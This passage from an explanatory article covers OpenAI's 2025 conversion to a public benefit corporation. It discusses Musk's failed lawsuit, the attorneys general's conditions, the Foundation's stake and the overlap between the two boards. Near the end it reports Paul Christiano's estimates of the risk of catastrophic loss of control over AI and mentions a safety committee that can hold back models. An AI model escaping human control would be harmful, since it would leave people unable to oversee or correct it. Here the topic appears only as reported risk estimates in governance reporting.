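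The judge offered a trial in autumn 2025, but it took place only after OpenAI had completed the conversion. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims, for which he was seeking $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It is unclear whether he has appealed.

The verdict does not establish that the charity received a fair price or that its directors handled their conflicts of interest properly. Twitter's shareholders could have asked a court to examine the poison pill, but donors to a charity usually have no such right. The state attorneys general were therefore mainly responsible for examining the price and the conflicts.

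### The 2025 conversion

OpenAI's original plan would have ended nonprofit control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) said the new plan took Altman "only partway toward his goal".

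The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025 and removed the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

OpenAI's main argument for the change was that it needed more money than investors would provide if their returns were capped. Meyer reported that Altman's dismissal had alarmed investors, who told him they did not want the nonprofit's board to be able to endanger their money again. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* said investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion in recent investment if OpenAI missed deadlines for shedding its nonprofit controls. Altman said the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence, but not when there were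 several strong competitors. He also argued that the Foundation could become the best-funded nonprofit in the world.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set conditions in a memorandum with OpenAI, and Delaware's attorney general obtained similar ones. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on matters of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model. OpenAI also promised to stay in California.

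So the directors are not allowed to consider lost sales when deciding whether to delay for safety tests. On other matters, such as prices and acquisitions, they must still balance the mission against profit. Only shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation over how its directors strike that balance, so members of the public cannot enforce it themselves.

### What the charity gave up

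At the time of the conversion, investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion. This was more than the $97.4 billion Musk had offered, but OpenAI's valuation had risen since his bid. In February 2025 investors were discussing a valuation of around $300 billion, at which 26% would have been worth $78 billion.

The two sums were also for different things. Musk offered to buy all of the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. The Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received shares that it could not easily sell and that might lose value. It also got a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Control of OpenAI has never been sold, so a proper comparison of the two deals would require an estimate of what that control is worth.

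Critics object that the nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above the caps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimated that it lost more than $250 billion, even if it kept as much control as before, and thought a loss above $500 billion was plausible. These estimates depend on how likely enormous profits are. The higher one exceeds investors' entire valuation of OpenAI at the time, so it can be right only if they badly underestimated the company's prospects. Still, OpenAI had designed the caps for the kind of success that investors may have underestimated.

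Michael Dorff of UCLA also objected on legal grounds before the conversion, arguing that a nonprofit should be able to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct, and OpenAI's was not. OpenAI could reply that the final restructuring kept the mission, and the attorneys general let the conversion proceed.

### One group of directors, two boards

The Foundation's control of the company also depends on who its directors are. When the conversion took effect, all but one of them also sat on the company's board, including Altman and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. If the Foundation tried to replace the company's board, most of the Foundation's directors would be voting on their own removal. However, sitting on both boards makes them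 more likely to learn about the company's products from the company itself.

In his AGL article, Humphery-Jenner insists that directors must serve all shareholders, whoever put them on the board. But on safety, OpenAI's conditions require the company's directors to follow the mission even if every shareholder except the Foundation would prefer otherwise.

The Foundation's power over appointments is also a stronger takeover defence than Twitter's poison pill. A bidder could buy most of OpenAI's shares and still be unable to choose a director. By Humphery-Jenner's usual standard this is entrenchment, much like Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta. His research on hard-to-value companies suggests a possible justification, because OpenAI is innovative and its future profits are very uncertain. But that study measured gains for shareholders, and the Foundation's control exists partly to let directors put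 other goals ahead of those gains.

To separate the two boards further, the attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano gave his subjective estimates of the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI as 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He asked people not to take his appointment as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.
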